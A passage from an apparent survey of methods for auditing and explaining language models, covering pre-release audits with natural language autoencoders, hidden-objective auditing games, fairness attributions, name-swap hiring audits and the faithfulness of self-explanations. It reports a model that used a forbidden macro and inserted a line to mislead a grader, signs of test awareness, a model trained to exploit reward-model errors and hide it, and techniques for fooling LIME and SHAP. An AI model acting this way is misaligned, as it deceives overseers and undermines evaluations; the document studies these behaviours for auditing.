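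Han and colleagues then measured this pattern. For each test pair, they fitted a curve relating each training example's word overlap to its influence. The curve is U-shaped if the examples with the strongest influence, for or against the answer, have the highest overlap, and the coefficient of its squared term measures how pronounced the U is. For specially written pairs with complete overlap, the coefficient averaged 0.0033, whether the model answered "yes" or "no". So the model appeared to use overlap even when it answered "no". For 50 ordinary pairs, the average was only 0.00065, which suggests overlap mattered much less. When the researchers inserted "not" into the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap dropped from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

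Han and colleagues call a pattern in the influential examples a "necessary" but not "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model used it. An employer who found such a pattern would still have to edit resumes and query the screener to check whether the screener used it. Other researchers had already suspected overlap and written the special pairs to test for it, so Han and colleagues mostly confirmed an existing suspicion. The method is also slow. Ranking 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics processor, even after the researchers had made the model and the training set smaller to save time.

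### Audits of large language models before release

Developers of large language models now look for faults in activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Someone then has to work out what each feature means.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces readable text instead. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. One copy of the model, V, turns an activation h into a short description, and another copy, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average error:

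loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description is good by this standard if it lets R recover the activation, even if the description is false or unreadable. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions in plain language.

Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The problem was visible in the answers, but its cause was unclear. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

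In another case, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions referred to this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. A reviewer could have found the macro by reading the code. The descriptions added a probable motive, which is harder to verify.

Explanations may be most useful for checking the audits themselves. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of cases when a model was tested for destructive actions while coding, though the model never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote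 the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed level in all of them. They consider the percentages useful for comparing tests, but not as estimates of how often the model thinks it is being tested.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, including quotations and details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. The researchers can catch these by checking the text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. They therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens, treat them as hypotheses and test them by other means.

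An auditing game tests the tools against a known answer. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The model had learned from invented documents that described 52 supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its trainers then taught it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

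Earlier successes on this model depended on access to its training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit using an AI agent without access to the data. The agent identified the underlying objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3% without them, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model. The descriptions helped the agent connect the model's odd behaviours to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number it found, since it could find those by talking to the model. When the agent could search the documents the model was first trained on, it did well without the descriptions.

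AuditBench is less encouraging for tools that examine a model's internals. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool needed no access to the model's internals and used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

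Internal tools helped on the easier targets, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four points. In one version of a model biased against AI regulation, conversation revealed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but two tools that used only inputs and outputs reached 15. The agent also sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

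These results do not contradict Anthropic's. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and their agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave clear traces in the activations. Some models with planted faults also mention them in their outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model's outputs mentioned its planted bias and how often auditors found the bias without tools for inspecting the model's internals. A high success rate in such a game may therefore be weak evidence that auditors can find faults that never appear in a model's outputs.

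Current evidence suggests that behavioural tests are better than explanations of a large model's internals for discovering what the model does wrong. Explanations are more useful for finding out why it goes wrong and for checking whether the tests can be trusted.

### How little a clean audit certifies

Developers can test a suspected fault by changing the input or the training data and checking how the output changes. If an audit finds no faults, they have no specific fault to test, so the value of that result depends on how often the audit would detect a fault that was present.

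Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that her model has a hidden objective like the one in the auditing game. She runs an audit that finds such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance that the model has the fault is now

(0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80) = 0.175

so the clean result has lowered it from 20% to 17.5%. The best tool in AuditBench, with its 58% success rate, would lower it to 9.5%. But on the hardest group of models in that benchmark the tools averaged only 22%, which would leave the chance at about 16%. The developer does not know which group her own model resembles. The benchmark also ignores wrong guesses, so in practice she would have to investigate up to ten suspicions per attempt.

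Repeating the audit helps only if its errors are independent across runs. If the tools cannot reveal a certain kind of fault, a hundred clean runs give no more evidence that the fault is absent than one does.

The same problem affects anyone who reads explanations for a classifier. If a reviewer reads them for 300 random applications and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that a given fault affects fewer than 1% of applications, because she would have only about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affected 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that every explanation is faithful and that she recognises the fault whenever it appears. If she recognises it only half the time, she can rule out only faults that affect more than 2% of applications.

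## Can explanations show that a model is biased?

A reviewer looking for bias against a protected group starts out knowing more than one looking for faults in general. She can name the group and list many of the words that identify it. She still has to decide what counts as bias, because a model can satisfy one common definition of fairness while violating another.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

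Group fairness compares how well a model works for different groups. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure departures from it as

disparity = Σ |metric for group g − average metric|, summed over the groups

The metric can be accuracy, the false positive rate or the false negative rate. Suppose the resume screener rejects 30% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men. The average is 25% and each group lies 5 points from it, so the disparity is 10 points. To compute this, an employer needs many applications and a reliable record of who was suitable. American regulators use a cruder measure, the four-fifths rule, which needs no such record. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's rate is initial evidence of discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi,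 2026) includes the rule in a proposed audit.

Individual fairness concerns one person. It requires the model to give the same result if her protected attribute changes and everything else stays the same:

individual unfairness of x = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

Here f is the model's probability for the label it chose for x. The average is over copies x′ of the text that replace its identity words with those of another group. For the chess captain, replacing "women's" with "men's" lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.59 to 0.39, so the individual unfairness is 0.20.

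A screener that ignores "women's" but penalises career breaks has an individual unfairness of zero on this test, yet it may still reject suitable women more often than suitable men. Conversely, a screener that favours women for half of the jobs and men for the other half can have equal overall error rates for women and men, even though the swap changes many of its decisions.

Wang and colleagues found such a conflict in a BERT model that detects toxic comments. They added copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped, a standard way to reduce bias. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points out of 100, but the disparity in false negatives, the toxic comments that the model missed, rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Anyone asking whether an explanation can reveal bias therefore has to specify the kind of bias. An attribution describes a single output,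 so it bears much more directly on individual fairness than on group fairness.

### Do attributions flag biased predictions?

Wang and colleagues tested this on hate speech detection, where a classifier that associates "Muslim" with abuse may suppress harmless comments. They used two online comment datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and studied race (black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They excluded comments with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They fine-tuned two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three small generative models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, to judge whether a comment was toxic.

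They explained the predictions with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, including attention, gradients, deletion and Kernel SHAP. From each explanation they took one number, the model's reliance on identity words:

reliance = the attribution of the identity word whose attribution is largest in absolute value

In the chess captain's application, "women's" is the only identity word. Deleting it lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.59 to 0.38, so her reliance score is 0.21, close to her individual unfairness of 0.20. The two measures can differ. A screener that penalizes any mention of a person's sex would have a high reliance score on "women's", but its individual unfairness would be zero because it would penalize "men's" equally.

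Wang and colleagues then computed the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values. The table gives some results for race on Civil Comments. The last column shows each method's faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness on BERT, out of 100.

| Method | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3 4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
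|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Deletion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Gradient norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Some attributions flag biased predictions, but a reviewer should treat a flag only as a reason to look further. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in individual unfairness, and one of 0.32 for about a tenth. The method also matters a great deal. Averaging the numbers in a word's gradient, instead of taking their norm, makes the scores nearly useless, as it did for BERT in the tests with planted shortcuts.

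More faithful explanation methods were not consistently better at finding bias. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers of the network, had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but was worse than plain attention at finding bias. Deletion scores without their signs had almost the lowest comprehensiveness but the best correlation with unfairness. Dropping the sign mixes words that support the label with words that count against it, so masking the top-ranked words weakens the prediction much less. But the sign isn't needed to measure how strongly the model reacts to an identity word. Wang and colleagues add that faithfulness tests use masking to evaluate the scores of all words, while individual unfairness depends on the effect of swapping a few words. They advise against using faithfulness results to choose a method for fairness work.

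Wang and colleagues also asked language models directly which predictions were biased. Asked to review 4,000 of its own predictions on comments about race, Qwen3 4B flagged 86 as influenced by bias. Those 86 averaged 0.065 points of individual unfairness, against 2.59 for the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better. It flagged 399 predictions, which averaged 4.42 points against 2.35 for the others, but contained only about 17% of the total unfairness. When the researchers instead flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms, that half averaged 5.02 points, against 0.09 for the other half, and contained about 98% of the total.

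That last result may partly reflect the model's confidence. When a model is nearly certain, gradients are close to zero and swapping a word barely changes the prediction. The gradient norm may therefore distinguish uncertain predictions from certain ones as much as it distinguishes biased predictions from unbiased ones. Comparing it with a simple measure of uncertainty would show how much the attribution itself contributes.

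There is also the practical objection that computing reliance requires a list of identity words, and a reviewer with that list can swap the words and measure individual unfairness directly with one or two extra queries. Attribution is more useful where natural swaps are hard to write or the list is incomplete. In one check, Wang and colleagues computed reliance from only five pronouns and measured unfairness with a full list of 222 words per gender. The attributions worked almost as well as before.

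The same methods also did well on a set of Twitter posts labelled for sentiment. However, Wang and colleagues excluded models that reason in writing before they answer, because their predictions depended mostly on that reasoning and not directly on the input. The results therefore do not carry over to many of the systems that employers can buy in 2026.

### Choosing a fairer model, or training one

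A developer with several candidate models might want to pick the one that relies least on identity words. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on seven versions of each classifier and four of each generator, most of which they had debiased. They ranked the versions by average reliance on identity words across 200 to 500 validation comments, then compared this ranking with one based on individual unfairness on a separate test set. No explanation method consistently predicted the test ranking as well as measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments, which matched the test ranking exactly for the generators. Debiasing can change a model's attributions as well as its behaviour, so reliance scores are harder to compare between models than within one.

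For group fairness, neither the attributions nor the disparities on the validation comments predicted the ranking on the test set better than chance. An employer who compares two screeners' error rates on a few hundred applications may be choosing based on noise.

Attributions were more helpful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words:

total loss = task loss + α × average reliance on identity words

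They tried several values of α and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the racial disparity in BERT's false negatives fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. But when they selected models for equal accuracy across groups, that disparity rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points. Across the other methods, the most consistent gain was also in false negatives. Developers who use this penalty should afterwards measure each kind of fairness they care about, because improving one does not guarantee improving another.

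### When a clean explanation misleads

If a reviewer checks every identity word and finds scores close to zero, the screener may still be biased, even when the explanation is faithful.

A model may rely on a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it, such as the word "captured" in Amazon's recruiting tool. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers may also infer gender from signals left in anonymised resumes, and the wording of a resume contains many such signals. Earlier research reviewed by Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their developers exclude protected attributes from the input.

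An attribution can highlight a proxy, but the reviewer needs facts about the applicants to recognise it as one. Suppose the word "volunteer" lowers the chance of an interview by 0.10 wherever it occurs, and it occurs in 40% of women's applications and 20% of men's. It then lowers women's average chance by 0.04 and men's by 0.02, a difference of 0.02. The explanation provides only the 0.10. Calculating the 40% and 20% requires records of applicants' sex, which the employer may not have. Testing the model by swapping "women's" for "men's" would not reveal this penalty, because "volunteer" would stay in the application.

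The cue may also be outside the resume. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small open models 40 invented job advertisements and candidate profiles that differed only in the stated gender. When an advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the models recommended the job less strongly to women than to men (an effect size of 0.309, where 0 means no difference). Cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty. An explanation that scores only the applicant's words would miss the effect of the advertisement's wording. In the main comparison, the job titles changed along with the wording (for example, from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator"), so the adjectives may not be the whole cause.

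Bias can also be spread over many words. If each of 40 words lowers an applicant's chance by 0.005, together they lower it by 0.20, as much as the swap of "women's" did. A display of the top ten words would show at most 0.05 of that, in scores small enough to be mistaken for noise. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) had four models write nearly a million resume summaries while varying the race and gender that the candidates' names suggested. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes of praise and criticism. These shifts would also be hard to see in one document. In a simulated hiring process, they made decisions unstable in both directions instead of consistently harming one group, and an audit that looks only at average gaps could miss the effect.

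Finally, a developer can hide bias on purpose. In 2020, three groups of researchers showed this for different explanation methods. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, and Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. A model can learn to recognise the altered inputs and give unbiased answers to them, while still discriminating on real ones. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention weight on words they still used. Dimanov and colleagues trained models so that several explanation methods at once gave less importance to a protected attribute, although the models remained unfair.

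Wang and colleagues took their training penalty from Dimanov and colleagues, so the same formula can either reduce bias or disguise it. One difference is that Dimanov and colleagues chose α for accuracy, while Wang and colleagues chose it to balance accuracy and measured fairness. Wang and colleagues then checked whether attributions could still find biased predictions in BERT models trained with the penalty. Deletion scores and most gradient norms worked about as well as before, but attention became much less useful, especially when the penalty had targeted attention itself.

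This is good evidence that honest debiasing can leave some explanation methods able to detect remaining bias. It is weaker evidence about a dishonest vendor, who could keep training the model until the auditor's preferred method showed no bias. Swapping the name on a resume is a harder test to defeat this way, because the altered resume looks like any other.

### Debiasing a legal classifier

If bias and explanations changed together, a reviewer could treat a change in one as a sign of a change in the other. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests whether they do, using 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model, LegalBERT, uses the facts of a case to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant says the state violated.

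Their method of debiasing draws on a psychological theory that people stereotype groups along two dimensions, warmth and competence. During training, a penalty pushed apart the model's internal representations of 38 pairs of opposites along these dimensions. El Kacemi and colleagues trained the model with and without the penalty, using five random seeds, and obtained these averages:

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
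|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 (higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in prediction rates, gender (lower is fairer) | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in prediction rates, ethnicity (lower is fairer) | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency of SHAP explanations, top 10% of tokens (lower is more faithful) | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Performance and fairness stayed within the variation between seeds, but the explanations became less faithful in all five runs. Integrated gradients changed in the same direction. The theory of stereotypes was apparently not the cause, because when El Kacemi and colleagues paired the same words at random, fairness again stayed flat and sufficiency again got worse, from 0.123 to 0.162 for the top 5% of tokens. An auditor who monitored only the explanations would have seen a consistent change and could have mistaken it for a change in fairness.

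The group measurements are rough because El Kacemi and colleagues assigned cases to groups by keywords. This put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in the protected group for gender and left only 69 for comparison. The split for ethnicity was less extreme, at 136 to 864. The sufficiency test replaces at least 90% of the text with mask tokens, so the penalty may have changed how the model responds to unfamiliar input rather than how it processes a real case. Because fairness did not change, the experiment cannot show whether a successful repair would also change the explanations.

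This result agrees with earlier work on the same court's cases. El Kacemi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Brandl and colleagues tried five methods of promoting fairness and concluded that fairness and explainability were largely independent. Sufficiency hardly changed in their study. Both results support measuring fairness directly.

### Name-swap audits

The most direct way to measure individual unfairness in hiring is to send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. Economists have used this method since before language models existed. In the best-known experiment, which Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, applications with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

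Researchers have since run the same test on models, with conflicting results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi summarise two of the audits. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank resumes by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. An and colleagues (2025) submitted more than 360,000 randomised resumes to leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored Black men lower and Black women higher. These effects partly cancel, so an audit that pooled men and women could have missed both. Averaging across jobs can hide effects in a similar way. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that Wilson and Caliskan averaged their measures over many combinations of job description and candidate ranking, and re-analyses their data as a case study in clearer reporting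 of risk.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs, answering only "yes" or "no" on whether to call each candidate back. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large American employers. Every later model had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80.

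Names can affect individual answers even when the average gap is small. Among the models released from 2024 onwards, the most consistent model gave the two candidates different answers in 547 pairs (2.3%), and the least consistent in 3,643 (15.2%). Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since two white-associated names might also produce different answers. Repeating the audit with pairs of names from the same group would show how many.

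Because the name is the only difference within a pair, an audit can establish that the name caused the different answer without using attribution. It does not show why the name matters. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected an earlier bias and then moved closer to neutrality. The pattern fits this account, but the audit did not test it. The audit also used only one prompt and switched off reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, so an employer who uses a model differently needs to run her own audit.

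The table compares what a reviewer of the resume screener would learn from each approach if the screener had one of the faults described above.

| Fault in the screener | Error rates by group | Swapping names or identity words | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It penalises "women's" | A gap, if enough applications contain the word | Detects the penalty | Usually highlights the word |
| It penalises a proxy | A gap | Misses the penalty | Highlights the proxy, which the reader must recognise |
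| It applies tiny penalties to many words | A gap | Misses the penalties | Gives scores too small to notice |
| Its developer has hidden a penalty on "women's" from LIME | A gap | Detects the penalty | LIME finds nothing, but another method may |
| It reacts to names equally in both directions | No gap | Detects the changed decisions | May highlight the name in single cases |

Group error rates cover the widest range of harms to a group, but they need data on applicants' sex and suitability, and they do not identify a cause. Swaps establish a cause, but only for the words the reviewer swapped. Attribution helps most when the model relies on a proxy for sex.

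### Tracing a gender error in translation

Researchers in machine translation have used attribution to look for the source of a bias and then acted on what they found. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test set of sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine form of "doctor". All six systems tested were prone to gender errors in all eight target languages.

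*A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) ran the test on two larger models, Flan-T5 and mT0. When translating into Spanish, mT0 gave the right gender for 86% of men in stereotypically female jobs but only 12% of women in stereotypically male ones. It was right for only 37% of women even in stereotypically female jobs, so it was defaulting to the masculine and not merely following stereotypes.

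To find out why, Attanasio and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how much the English pronoun contributed to the translated job title. They report that the pronoun's score was about 14% lower when the models mistranslated a woman's job than when they translated it correctly, and conclude that the models had overlooked the pronoun. This evidence is shaky because the caption of the table reporting this figure implies that the score was higher for mistranslations, and because in several comparisons the pronoun scored higher for women than for men although the models made more mistakes about women.

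The repair is better evidence that the scores carried useful information. Attanasio and colleagues took four of the sentences in which the pronoun had scored lowest, translated them by hand and added them to the prompt as examples. Flan-T5's accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for four randomly chosen examples. The performance gap between men and women fell from 7.2 to 2.1 points, compared with 4.1 for the random examples. In German, accuracy rose by only about two points, and the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical jobs widened. Selection may also explain part of the advantage over random examples, because Attanasio and colleagues report the best of three versions of their prompt but a single fixed version of the random one.

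Swapping the pronoun in a sentence can test more directly whether a model uses it. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) translated pairs of sentences into Italian that differed only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if the model got the gender right in both. TowerInstruct, a model trained to follow translation instructions, got the gender right in 58.6% of individual sentences but in only 36.7% of pairs. Before that training, the model got 12.3% of pairs right. Many correct translations had therefore come from a default gender that happened to match the pronoun. Manna and colleagues also replaced the pronouns with "they" to measure the default, and found that the instruction training made it less masculine.

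These swaps show that a model often ignores the pronoun, but not what it uses instead. Attribution can suggest an answer. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for explaining generated text, examined translations into English from Turkish, whose pronouns do not mark gender. The occupation word's attribution score for the English pronoun correlated with labour statistics, which suggests that the model was inferring gender from the occupation. A developer could test this by changing only the occupation in a sentence.

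## Can a language model's own account of its decision be believed?

Most people who want to know why a language model rejected an applicant will ask the model rather than compute attributions or swap names. The reply, called a self-explanation, is now the most common kind of explanation because it takes one query, comes in plain language and needs no special access. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the size of these models, and often their owners' secrecy, make gradient methods nearly impossible to apply. A customer may therefore have little else to rely on.

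Suppose the screener from the earlier examples is such a model, and it rejects the chess captain with the words "Strong Python skills, but captaining a club is not enough leadership experience". This reason is clear and relevant to the job, but the model may have rejected the candidate for a different one.

### Why a fluent reason proves little

Language models can justify decisions they never made. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each scenario stated a decision, which the model had to explain. Veldanda then asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. Apart from four technical failures, the models supplied both justifications every time. None of these justifications could have described the model's reasons for the decision, because the model had not made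 it.

A model's written reasons can affect its answer only if they come first, because the model generates each word from the text before it. That text also includes the resume, so the word "women's" can affect the answer without appearing in any written step. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that flattery, hallucination and bias can produce coherent but misleading accounts. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so the request may change the decision it was meant to explain.

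### Omission and false citation

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an account incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. The table uses invented numbers to show both failures for the chess captain. Each effect is the size of the change when someone deletes the word, and the last column assumes that the employer has asked for the decision and its reasons 100 times.

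| Word in the application | Effect on the chance of an interview | Share of accounts that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.26 | 80% |
| women's | 0.21 | 0% |
| captain | 0.02 | 70% |
| chess | 0.01 | 10% |

The accounts omit "women's" and falsely cite "captain" as a reason. The omission matters most to an auditor because it may hide discrimination. The applicant has more reason to worry about the false citation, since they might spend a year gaining leadership experience that would barely change the result.

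### Planting a cue

The oldest test for omissions is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer and check whether the model's account mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tried this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but the models hardly ever mentioned the cues in their written reasoning.

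Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. They then computed

reveal rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

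with a correction for answers that switched by chance. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had influenced their answer.

These rates, though low, may be an improvement on earlier models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but it used different questions, hints and methods of judging the text. The judging method makes a large difference. Across all the models in that study, one automated judge found that 69.7% of the accounts acknowledged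 the hint, while another method found 82.6%.

*Lie to Me* also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would normally read. In a rough keyword count, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 95.5% of its reasoning texts but only 72.5% of its answers. Of the other models, only Qwen3.5-27B was nearly as consistent. A recruiter who sees only the final answer may therefore miss a factor that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

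There are two good objections to the planted-cue test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. A short account has to leave something out, and what it includes may still be true. This doesn't help much in an audit of discrimination, because the auditor is looking for the omitted factor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises the other objection, that newer models follow such cues less often. The test can measure almost nothing in a model that ignores planted cues, and the model's accounts of other decisions may be no better than before.

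In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial and open models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details about the employer, such as its name, culture and selectivity, differences in interview rates by race and sex reached 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could also infer a candidate's group from ordinary details such as a college affiliation. The resulting bias did not show in their written reasoning, so an auditor could not have found it by searching that reasoning for references to race or sex.

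Telling a model to ignore a cue may make the cue's remaining influence harder to see. Luo and colleagues added a user's passing opinion to multiple-choice questions. When the opinion changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B gave it as a reason 22.5% of the time and Gemma 4 12B 12.0%. After the researchers told the models to disregard the user's opinions, some answers still followed them, but the share of those answers that acknowledged the opinion fell to 1.9% for Qwen and zero for Gemma. An employer who adds "ignore the applicant's sex" to the prompt should therefore test the decisions again, not just check that the accounts no longer mention sex.

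### Comparing real effects with stated reasons

A planted cue can reveal only whether the model's account omits that cue. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to every factor in a question. They change one factor at a time, such as a candidate's age, and measure how much the model's answers change. They also record how often the model's accounts cite that factor as a cause. The more closely the two measures agree across factors, the more faithful the accounts are.

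In their best-known example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes and left the ages and skills alone, the 54-year-old's chance of being picked rose from 26% to 70%. The model's accounts of its choices cited traits and skills more than 80% of the time and age more than 60%, but never gender. In one account from the swapped version, the model credited the older candidate with more life and work experience, although that candidate had been just as old in the original version, when the model usually chose the younger one.

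Luo and colleagues use a simplified version of the measure:

r = correlation between the effect of each factor and the share of accounts that cite it

For the four words in the chess captain's table, r is 0.15. It would rise to 0.99 if the accounts cited "women's" 70% of the time and never cited "captain". On 100 questions from a test of social stereotypes, three recent open models scored between 0.62 and 0.78, so their accounts were far from random. Even so, for Qwen3.5-27B, 12 factors had a much larger effect than the accounts implied, and 25 had a much smaller one. False citations, which the planted-cue tests don't check for, were thus about twice as common as omissions in that sample.

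### Making the decision fit the account

Luo and colleagues change the decision to match the model's account instead of trying to get a more accurate account. A second model lists the factors in the input and deletes those the account does not cite. The original model then decides again in a fresh conversation. If the screener leaves "women's" out of its account, it makes the second decision from an application without that word.

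On the questions that included a user's opinion, the method raised r from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. The conditions were favourable because the researchers used only questions on which the opinion had changed the answer, and each question had two factors. On the stereotype questions, the gains were smaller and the margins of error overlapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, the method halved the number of omitted factors, from 12 to 6. It does not target false citations, but combining it with a technique that splits the question into parts cut them from 25 to 12.

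The method works only if the model cites the same factors each time. Qwen3.5-9B did not, so each run deleted different things and the number of omissions did not fall. The method also treats factors as independent, so it can delete "women's" and keep a proxy such as "Smith College". If the first account leaves out a real qualification, the model will not consider it in the second decision. A better score on this test therefore does not guarantee a better hiring decision, and an employer who uses the method should check what it deletes.

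### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues start from a practical idea of faithfulness, which is that a good account should help someone predict how the model will treat similar cases. They gave 18 models questions from seven datasets, including heart disease, income, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. Another model, the predictor, saw the question, the answer and a related question that differed in at most two features. It guessed the first model's answer to the related question, once without the account and once with it. The researchers used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions, and measured

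gain = (accuracy with the account − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the account raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the account removed.

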